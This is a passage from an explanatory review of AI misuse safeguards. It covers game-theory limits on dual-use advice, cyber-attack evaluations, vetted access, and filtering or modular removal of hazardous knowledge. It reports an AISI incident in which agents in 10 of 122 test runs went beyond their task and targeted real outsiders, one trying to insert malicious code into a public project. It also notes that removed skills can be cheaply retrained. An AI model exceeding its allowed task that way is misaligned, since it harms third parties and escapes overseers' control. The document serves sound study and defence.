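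Tu and Tu's results illustrate how much this similarity matters. On 500 new tasks in the environment where they had trained the model, training raised the share of attempts that succeeded without using excess authority from 64.36% to 98.48%, and lowered the share that succeeded but used excess authority from 4.56% to 0.79%. The trained model made 988 more safe and successful attempts, and the fall in excess authority accounts for only 109 of them, so most of that gain came from greater competence. Tu and Tu trained the model three times and reported the best version. The other two reached only about 86% on a smaller set of the tasks.

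On ToolPrivBench, which tests a different kind of choice, the training made no difference until it included tasks in a similar style. An explicit instruction to use the fewest privileges then lowered the rate further, from 38.1% to 26.7%. Tu and Tu conclude that their method should supplement permission checks and sandboxes, not replace them. Both studies trained small models, and larger ones may apply what they learn more widely.

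### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

In July 2026, a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, went wrong because it relied partly on the agents' restraint. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times using seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond its task and targeted real people or organisations on the live internet.

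AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took them in 9 of its 43 test runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

The conditions were unlike those in which most people use agents. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task, although agents also went too far in runs without that mistake. AISI could not be sure whether the agents understood that they were affecting real people. The 10 runs are therefore little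 evidence of how often commercial agents do such things, but they are strong evidence that capable models can do them without any attacker or malicious user.

A maintainer did stop the worst attempt while examining a proposed change to their own project. That put them in a much better position to spot trouble than a user clicking through a long series of permission prompts. But AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

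One lesson AISI drew was that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening controls on internet access, adding real-time monitoring, and reconsidering how it designs tests. Its evaluators now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which they previously treated as the default.

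## Can an AI help defenders without helping attackers?

Sandboxes, labels and approvals limit what an agent can do with its authority. They do little when the answer itself is dangerous, because a person who means harm can use it without further help from the agent. For example, a description of a software flaw is useful both to engineers fixing it and to an intruder trying to exploit it.

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) give an everyday example of the problem in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. They told Claude Opus 5.5 that they wanted to make a coworker unhappy and asked for strategies, and it refused. When they instead said they suspected a coworker of planning this against them and asked what to expect, it listed tactics with examples. Anyone who wanted to make a coworker unhappy could therefore get the tactics by claiming to be the target.

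A smarter AI might find a different answer that helps only sincere people. Mattsson and colleagues used game theory to study whether such an answer always exists.

### A theorem about public advice

They model the conflict as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker loses whatever the defender gains. Suppose a guard can watch either a warehouse or an office while a thief breaks into one of them. The thief gets £3,000 from an unwatched warehouse, £1,000 from an unwatched office, and nothing from a building the guard is watching. The guard's best strategy is to watch the warehouse three-quarters of the time, at random, because the thief then gets only £750 on average from either building. The thief's best strategy is to try the warehouse a quarter of the time, also at random, which costs the guard £750 on average whichever building the guard watches.

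Strategies like these are easy to find for two buildings but harder for thousands. In the model, neither player can always find their best strategy alone, but an AI can find it and advise them. The theorem is that if an AI gives both players the same advice, and that advice always lets the defender find their best strategy, then it also always lets the attacker find theirs.

The formal version starts with a table A of the defender's payoffs, which has a row for each of the defender's choices and a column for each of the attacker's. If the defender picks rows with probabilities p and the attacker picks columns with probabilities q, the defender's average payoff is pᵀAq. The highest average the defender can guarantee is the value of the game:

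v = max_p min_q pᵀAq

The defender's best strategy, p\*, guarantees at least v, and the attacker's best strategy, q\*, holds the defender to v. The theorem covers "generic" games, which excludes only rare cases with coincidental ties. It assumes that the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, along with any problem that reduces to computing a determinant, such as a system of linear equations, but nothing harder. These three conditions then can't all hold:

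1. Maximal helpfulness: in every game, the advice lets the defender compute p\*.
2. Non-maximal harmfulness: in at least one game, the advice doesn't let the attacker compute q\*.
3. No situational awareness: both players get the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

The proof begins with p\*, which the attacker can compute if the defender can, because the attacker sees the same advice and is at least as able. The attacker can then easily get q\* from p\*, because p\* shows which choices matter. Suppose there are 1,000 buildings and the guard's best strategy uses only 20 of them. A thief who knows that strategy can calculate which targets are best against it, and in a generic game there will be exactly 20. The thief's best strategy uses only those targets, with probabilities that make all 20 of the guard's choices equally good for the guard. This gives 20 equations, and the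 probabilities must add up to 1, which gives another. The thief can solve these 21 equations for the 21 unknowns, which are the 20 probabilities and v.

Any two of the conditions can hold together. The AI can advise the defender privately, advise everybody, or give no advice at all.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem defines harm more narrowly than people usually do. A defender who plays p\* is guaranteed v even against an attacker who knows p\*. If the guard split the time evenly between the buildings, a thief who noticed would always choose the warehouse and take £1,500 on average. Public advice would cut the average loss to £750, even though the thief could read it too. The guard would lose only the chance that the thief would have made a mistake.

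The theorem also doesn't measure how steep the tradeoff is. It rules out perfect help in every game, but a slightly imperfect AI might still give defenders most of what they need and attackers much less. Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that their computational model makes this hard to quantify.

"Harder" also has a technical meaning here. Ordinary computers can solve large zero-sum games reasonably quickly, and the theorem relies on a widely believed conjecture that adding more processors wouldn't speed up the work much. To show that the result doesn't depend on this kind of difficulty, Mattsson and colleagues give another game, in which a defender divides resources of different strengths between two targets. The defender wants to split them into two equally strong groups. Sixty resources can be divided in 2⁶⁰ ways, more than a billion billion, and nobody knows a method that finds an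 even split quickly in every case. The attacker should choose the first target two-thirds of the time if an even split exists, and half the time if it doesn't. The defender's best plan uses an even split whenever there is one, so an attacker who sees the published plan learns which case applies.

The assumptions about the players may matter more in practice. Defenders often know things that attackers don't, such as how their network is arranged, and advice that depends on this knowledge may be useless to an outsider. Most conflicts also aren't zero-sum, and many people who ask an AI about security have no particular opponent. Mattsson and colleagues chose zero-sum games because help and harm are easy to define in them.

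### Choosing what to reveal

Their second model concerns information instead of computing power, and it makes the disadvantage of public advice easy to calculate. In one game, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the defender and attacker each search one. A player who finds it alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both find it or both miss it, each gets ½.

Without advice, each player gets ½ on average. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender always finds it. The attacker guesses right half the time, so the defender gets ½ in those games and 1 in the rest, for an average of ¾. If the AI tells both players, they both find the treasure and get ½ each. The advice therefore helps the defender in this game only if it is private.

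In another game, the AI can help the defender by publishing only some of its information. There are four equally likely situations. The result depends only on the defender's action in A and B, and only on the attacker's in C and D. Whoever controls the result wins if they know which situation they are in, and has an even chance if they have to guess.

| What the AI publishes | Defender's average in A and B | Defender's average in C and D | Overall |
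|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| The situation, always | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| The situation, only if it is A or B | 1 | ½ | ¾ |

When the AI stays silent, the attacker learns that the situation is C or D, but not which. A software company follows a similar policy when it announces a flaw that users can fix immediately and keeps quiet about one that has no fix yet. The policy works less well when users are slow to install the fix, because the announcement helps attackers in the meantime.

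Silence can also harm a defender by revealing weakness. In a game that isn't zero-sum, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who doesn't know which will make a minor attack that leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. If an AI announces that the defender is strong whenever this is true, it deters any attack in those cases and raises the payoff to 3. But the attacker then learns to treat silence as a sign of weakness and responds to it with a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. An AI that could commit to saying nothing in either case would do better, but it would have to forgo announcements that would help at the time.

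Finding the best policy is hard in general. Mattsson and colleagues cite a proof that, even in a restricted class of security games, computing the most a defender can gain from public signals is NP-hard, at least as hard as the problem of splitting resources evenly.

### Giving less than the best advice

An AI can also give everyone less than its best advice. Mattsson and colleagues asked Claude for an answer about the unkind coworker that would help only a sincere person. Claude replied that no answer could do this perfectly, but that it could leave out what a bad actor would want. It then suggested keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague or manager.

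That advice is more useful for defence than attack, but a sincere person might have wanted the examples too. Missing detail is a bigger problem for software engineers. A warning that a component has a flaw helps an attacker less than a working attack would, but the engineers may need the working attack to confirm the flaw and test their repair.

Mattsson and colleagues expect commercial pressure to discourage developers from building models that give deliberately weaker answers, since customers pay for help and developers train models to satisfy requests. A model that secretly did worse work could also mislead people who rely on it, whereas a defender who is openly refused at least knows to look elsewhere.

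### How good are models at attack?

Cybersecurity is a good test of these ideas because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. Developers may not need to train models specifically to attack. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks attack skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently.

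AISI measures this skill with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the run counts.

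| Range | Model | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The model's twelve successes were also all against the same network, which makes them weaker evidence than successes against twelve different networks.

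Results are more mixed in tests on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra is clearly a much better attacker than GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeding at 39% of the hard challenges compared with 17%, but neither model solved any in the top category.

Defenders can gain from the same progress. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for the digital signatures that let a recipient check who sent a message. The discovery helped defenders because HAWK's designers were able to withdraw it before anyone had deployed it. If banks had already been relying on HAWK, publishing the attack would have started a race between people replacing HAWK and people exploiting it.

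Most software is already in use, so that race is the usual situation. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month, according to the NCSC head. Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that those attacks exploited familiar weaknesses. Many of the victims could therefore probably have prevented them with ordinary precautions.

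Attackers and defenders don't benefit equally from access to the same model. A senior NCSC official warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One likely reason is that defenders have to keep their organisations running. An attacker whose agent crashes a server can try another server, but a hospital can't let an agent experiment on the system that holds its patients' records. Rescorla also thinks the situation favours attackers and may for some time.

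### Knowing who is asking

Developers can avoid the theorem if they know who will receive the advice. Mattsson and colleagues cite two cases from 2026 in which developers at first offered a new model only to approved organisations: Anthropic's Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software, and OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI went further in August by giving vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI also expanded Daybreak, its programme for giving defenders access to such models and other tools.

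OpenAI was then preparing to release GPT-6 Astra and had said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model meets OpenAI's definition of this level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal.

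Vetting lets a developer fully answer a power company's security team while refusing the same question from a stranger, but the stranger may also be a defender. Axios reports that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from leading models. A large company with a security department can prove its good intentions more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program, or a researcher with no employer to vouch for them. Such volunteers and researchers may also have the fewest other resources, so vetting can exclude some of the defenders who would benefit most.

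Some attackers will get through. Mattsson and colleagues suggest that an AI could ask questions that a real defender would find easier to answer than an attacker would, but note that an attacker could invent experiences or behave well for several conversations before asking for something dangerous. How well the questions work depends on what the AI can check and how hard it is to keep up the pretence. Even a perfect identity check wouldn't detect that an honest employee's agent had been hijacked through prompt injection.

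Developers can also give some users less help than others. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This keeps the model more useful for everyone else, but a wrongly flagged defender would lose help and might not know why.

Vetting achieves little if anyone can trick the public version of the model into giving the same help. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks in OpenAI's tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance could be higher, because attackers learn from refusals, or lower, because repeated attempts can get an account flagged.

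Attackers can also get AI from other sources. The NCSC attributes much of the falling cost of attacks to hacking software combined with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. Anyone can run an open model on their own computers and remove its safeguards, which is partly why Rescorla considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI.

In 2025, the best open models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on AISI's cyber tests, and AISI has since measured narrower gaps. It cautions that these gaps don't predict whether open models will match more recent jumps in ability. Vetted access may therefore be most valuable as a head start that gives approved defenders several months to find and repair flaws before attackers can get an equivalent model. Defenders lose this advantage if they don't install the repairs, or if the AI developer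 doesn't give access to the people responsible for the software.

### When is a restriction worth its cost?

Vetting and refusals both prevent some good uses along with the bad ones. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the misuse-use tradeoff and propose a way to estimate it. They multiply a value ratio, which compares the harm from misuse with the benefit from use, by a targetedness ratio, which compares the restriction's effects on each:

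- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

The product is the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost. Leaving aside the cost of running it, a restriction does more good than harm if the product is above 1.

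Suppose a model answers a million legitimate security questions a month, worth £20 each, and a thousand from attackers, which cause £5,000 of harm each. The value ratio is 0.25, so the model does four times as much good as harm even without a filter. Whether a filter would improve matters depends on how well it targets attackers:

| Filter | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Tradeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
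| Blocks 90% of attackers' questions and 5% of legitimate ones | £4.5 million | £1 million | 4.5 |
| Blocks 90% of attackers' questions and 30% of legitimate ones | £4.5 million | £6 million | 0.75 |
| Same as the first, but nine in ten blocked attackers get the answer elsewhere | £0.45 million | £1 million | 0.45 |

A filter that is worthwhile while a developer's model is far ahead can therefore do more harm than good once open models catch up. Exempting vetted defenders from the filter can reduce the benefit lost. But nobody knows most of these numbers, particularly the average harm of a misuse, which a single disaster could change enormously.

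Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer later measures, such as limiting the damage from misuse or punishing the people responsible, because more is known by then about what somebody has done. They think restricting an AI's abilities or access to them is justified when later measures aren't enough, the possible harm is great, and the restriction can be well targeted.

Researchers altered a drug-discovery program to look for poisonous molecules, and within hours it proposed more than 40,000, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Defending everyone against a new poison is very hard, so Anderljung and Hazell favour filtering such results and approving exceptions for people who develop countermeasures. They also want suppliers to screen orders for dangerous chemicals, because the molecules can't hurt anyone until someone makes them.

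They are more doubtful about stopping a model from writing spear-phishing messages, which are scams tailored to a particular victim. A fraudulent email can look just like a marketing email, so a filter would block many honest users. Some of the best protection comes later, such as software that screens incoming mail.

Hacking falls between these cases. The same request to find weaknesses in a network could come from its owner or an intruder, so filters are imprecise, but defenders can repair the weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Restrictions are therefore less necessary than for poisons when repairs are quick, and more necessary for systems that take years to replace, such as power station controls.

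### Does alignment make misuse easier?

Refusals and vetting are meant to direct a model's help towards the right people, but training a model to do what people want could also make it more useful to the wrong ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine this possibility for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that would surpass people at almost every kind of intellectual work. They call an AI aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want.

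They worry that an AGI with goals of its own might take control away from people. An aligned AGI would avoid this, but whoever directed it would gain enormous power and could use that power to dominate everyone else. People could hardly carry out such a plan with an AI that ignored their instructions, so alignment seems to make this kind of misuse possible.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the dilemma can be escaped, because it matters whose goals the AI shares and whether those goals can change. An AI aligned only with its owner may give no weight to anyone else's interests, while one aligned with everyone whose interests count morally would consider them all. An AI that always adopts its operators' latest goals is easier to misuse than one with fixed goals. But fixed goals are also dangerous, since people might be unable to correct them if they turned out to be wrong.

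In practice, they think many current techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models more helpful and honest, and therefore also better sources of dangerous information. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and a little further training can remove them. Someone who controls a model could use the same techniques to align it with malicious goals.

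This is a good reason to distrust alignment as a complete solution, but a weaker reason to do less of it. A model that nobody could direct would be useless to fraudsters and hospitals alike, so developers who want to sell a product will train it to follow instructions anyway. They must still decide how much effort to put into making it refuse harmful ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no equally direct route to misuse from work on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when somebody tries to manipulate it. OpenAI's results support this to some extent, since GPT-6 Astra was both more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and harder to trick into helping with attacks.

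They call their conclusion speculative, and they examined only a few techniques. They are more confident that some social measures, such as identity checks on customers and outside risk assessments before a model's release, could reduce the danger from misuse without increasing the danger from misalignment.

The effect of releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is harder to judge. Open release lets independent researchers study the model and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but it also lets anyone retrain the model for harm. A developer who releases the weights can no longer vet users or rely on the model's refusals, but can still keep dangerous knowledge out of the model before release.

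## Can dangerous skills be removed from a model while useful ones stay?

Vetting and refusals control who can use a dangerous skill, but the model still has it. Some researchers are trying to remove the skill instead, so that an impostor can't get it from the model and nobody has to guess who is asking. Developers could delete the relevant text before training, try to erase the knowledge afterwards, or concentrate the knowledge in a part of the network that they can switch off. These methods help only if the useful skills survive.

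### Leaving dangerous material out

Data filtering removes documents from the text that a language model learns to predict in pretraining, the first stage of its training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with material related to biological weapons. Their filter could work in two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms from a list of specialised biological vocabulary. About 92% of the documents contained too few to need further checking.
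2. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, read the rest and decided which to remove.

The strict version skipped the second stage and dropped every document the word list flagged, which removed 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase of training. A milder version used both stages in the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents there. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

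The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, on filtered and unfiltered text. They measured the targeted knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the choices together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They showed no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading and subjects other than biology.

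The filter was crude, however. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that its hazardous-biology classifier caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The models were also weak by current standards, so their general scores may not show what a stronger model would lose.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's advantage over chance shrank by about a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points. Scores on harmless tests did not drop significantly, but filtering too aggressively hurt performance, mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology. This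 is weaker evidence than *Deep Ignorance* provides, because the model knew little of the hazardous material to begin with and kept most of what it did know.

Deleting whole documents also discards their harmless parts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) instead filtered individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. The researchers either left a flagged token in the text without training the model to predict it, or replaced it with a placeholder. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous skill and tried to remove it while keeping biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

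Rathi and Radford also calculated that an unfiltered model would need only about 1/7,000 of the computing to predict medical text as well as a model trained with token filtering, and about 1/30 to match one trained with whole documents filtered out. If training took a year, an unfiltered model would reach the token-filtered model's level in about 75 minutes and the document-filtered model's level in about 12 days. Filtering set larger models back more, which is encouraging, although the largest model they tested was small.

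### How hard is it to put the knowledge back?

Durability matters most for open models, because anyone can retrain them. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. That was more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after pretraining had withstood.

Such retraining is still cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one run would cost about $50 in computing. Finding suitable text may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues point out that creating the WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000, and that genuinely dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. Filtering an open model's training data may therefore stop an amateur but not a well-funded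 group of specialists.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested the effect of removing viral proteins, whose sequences are mostly public, from the training data of protein language models. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from text, and biologists use them to predict things like the effect of a mutation. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as those trained with them at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

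Removing the restricted skills thus left the useful ones largely intact, but restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to the models or to the data. They are more hopeful about controlling the data, because their models mostly needed examples from a particular family of viruses to learn about it.

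### What became of unlearning?

Filtering means training a new model, which is expensive. Unlearning was meant to avoid that expense by adjusting a finished model so that it does worse on hazardous material and about as well as before on everything else. Early methods made models fail hazardous questions, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites later tests that found these methods mostly hid the knowledge instead of removing it, and that a little further training restored most of it.

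Researchers are still trying to make unlearning last. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares an older method with a strengthened version on a model with 7 billion parameters. The older method initially cut accuracy on WMDP-Bio to 26%, about the level of guessing. After retraining on 60 samples of the removed material, accuracy was 63% with the older method and 36% with the strengthened version. However, 60 samples is a very mild test compared with the 305 million tokens used in *Deep Ignorance*.

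Changes made after pretraining can also make filtering more effective. O'Brien and colleagues combined their filter with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing when it handles hazardous material. The combination resisted some attacks better than either method alone, but none of their defences withstood every attack.

### Knowledge with an off switch

A filtered model lacks the removed knowledge no matter who uses it. Developers could train one version for the public and others for specialists, but each would need its own training run. They could instead train one model on everything and confine each sensitive subject to its own removable part of the network.

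Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove biology from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only a reserved part of the network, which the researchers later deleted. For a given level of general knowledge, this removed more biology than filtering the training data did, though it made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient. Relearning the biology took 92 million tokens after either this method or strict filtering, compared with 13 million after an unlearning method.

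Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, works as follows:

1. Developers add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network.
2. When the model reads ordinary text, its general part learns. Sometimes a randomly chosen module also takes part, so that the general part works whether modules are on or off.
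3. When the model reads about virology, say, it uses both the general part and the virology module to make predictions. The module always learns from the text, but the general part learns only some of the time.
4. After training, developers can delete the virology module for the public and keep it for a vetted laboratory.

A single training run with four modules gives 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model. In the first test, the subjects were topics in children's stories. The table gives each method's score as a fraction of a full training run. A score of 0.77 means the model predicted the stories as well as an ordinary model did 77% of the way through training.

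| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched five separately trained models, while retraining almost completely reversed the unlearning. Scores on the removed topics stayed fairly high, probably because even a story about a removed topic, such as aliens, is mostly ordinary English.

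The team then used web pages, computer code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Averaged across subjects, GRAM again kept and removed about as much as filtering did. It did much better when the researchers hid half the labels marking sensitive text. The score on removed subjects, where lower is better, was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, because filtering let the unlabelled sensitive text train the whole network. With GRAM, the relevant module seems to absorb most of what the model learns from such text. Real training data contains many labelling mistakes, so this may be GRAM's most important advantage.

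These tests measured how well models predict text, not whether they can carry out dangerous tasks. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. When Anthropic announced them in July 2026, it had not used GRAM in any commercial model and was not sure it ever would.

GRAM has to be part of pretraining, whereas *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving the hazardous knowledge in an existing model into a part that can be removed. The method applies to "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. Hazardous text trains only a removable group of experts. The other experts train on general text without using that group, so that the hazardous knowledge they already contain fades.

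### Why some skills are easier to separate

Whether removing a dangerous skill makes a model less useful should depend on how much the knowledge behind that skill overlaps with the knowledge needed for the useful tasks people want to keep. Deleting knowledge that only the dangerous task requires doesn't impair the useful tasks. It prevents the dangerous task as long as the model can't do it without the deleted knowledge or reconstruct that knowledge.

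Narrow facts are well suited to removal. A dangerous biological project might depend on a few findings from specialised papers that a model doesn't need for explaining photosynthesis or helping a student with genetics. Filters can also recognise such papers by their vocabulary. *Position* (2026), a paper about how censors could use AI safety methods, says that simple filters such as keyword searches can remove particular facts or events, but that removing abstract concepts takes more sophisticated filters.

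Finding software flaws is a dangerous skill that is hard to separate from useful ones. A programmer who writes a login page has to recognise the mistakes that would let a stranger in, and an attacker looks for the same mistakes. AISI's view that attack skill is increasingly a by-product of better programming supports this. If every dangerous skill is also a useful one, removing any of them would make the programmer's assistant worse. Some parts of an attack, such as hiding from a security team, may be easier to separate, but people who test companies' defences need those skills too.

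The experiments described above don't test this contrast directly. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, while the general part of the network learned from billions of tokens of ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting such papers, but nobody tested whether it also made the model worse at finding flaws in programs. A better test would remove virology from one model and cyberattack skills from another until each failed its dangerous tasks equally often, then compare how much ordinary biology the first had lost with how much ordinary programming the second had lost.

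Some indirect evidence suggests that separating out dangerous skills makes a model worse at the skills it keeps. In the experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often the general part of the network could learn from the special topics. The model scored 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on removed topics when that part could never learn from them, compared with 0.97 and 0.89 when it always could. The loss in general ability would presumably be larger for subjects that overlap more than the topics of children's stories do. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that some skills may be impossible to separate cleanly by any method.

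*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that even scientific knowledge is hard to separate into hazardous and harmless parts, because the two share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. It proposes marking hazardous sentences during training instead of deleting them. This avoids damaging related harmless knowledge but leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model.

Filtering is also poorly suited to removing tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests can emerge without the model learning any particular fact. If so, filtering would do little to stop an agent from exceeding its instructions or following planted instructions.

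### Can an agent look up or work out what is missing?

A filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by putting a passage containing the answer before each question, and their filtered models did well. This is a serious weakness for agents, which routinely search the web and read documents, and so may fill gaps in their knowledge in the middle of a task.

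O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is that easy to find, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. This is persuasive for a single fact but less so for a project that requires finding and combining hundreds of them, since much of an agent's value is in doing that quickly. Developers can also restrict what an agent may search, but the protection then depends on the agent's authority again, and it wouldn't stop someone running an open model on their own computer.

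A capable model might also rebuild missing knowledge by reasoning. The attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview helped to find was new, so no filter could have removed it from the training data. Filters can remove known attacks, but removing the mathematical ability to discover new ones would make the model worse at mathematics. Filtering may work better in biology, where many facts come from experiments and can't be worked out by reasoning alone. An agent that could order experiments would weaken that protection.

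In their summary of the GRAM work, Roland and colleagues point out that removal sets larger models further back compared with unfiltered models of the same size, but that they are still better at the removed skills in absolute terms. A developer could therefore remove a growing share of a skill each year and still release a model that is better at it than the last one.

Removing a dangerous skill from a model also takes it away from legitimate specialists. Rathi and Radford's filtered model would be useless to a doctor, and by their scoring its answers to common health questions were ten times less correct than an unfiltered model's. One remedy is to combine switchable modules with some form of vetting. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler one: keep the knowledge out of the model, but let trusted users' models consult a restricted database. This relies on a filtered model's ability to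 use information it is given, which they elsewhere treat as a worrying weakness. But the database supplies only facts, so it would help a virologist more than a security engineer who needs a skill.

Somebody must also decide what counts as dangerous. *Position* warns that a government could use the same methods to keep historical events or political views out of a model. Users might not notice, because a model doesn't refuse to discuss something it has never learned about.

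### What refusals and classifiers cost

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and classifiers are separate programs that screen questions and answers. Both leave dangerous skills in place, so they don't make the model less competent at legitimate work, but they sometimes block that work by mistake.

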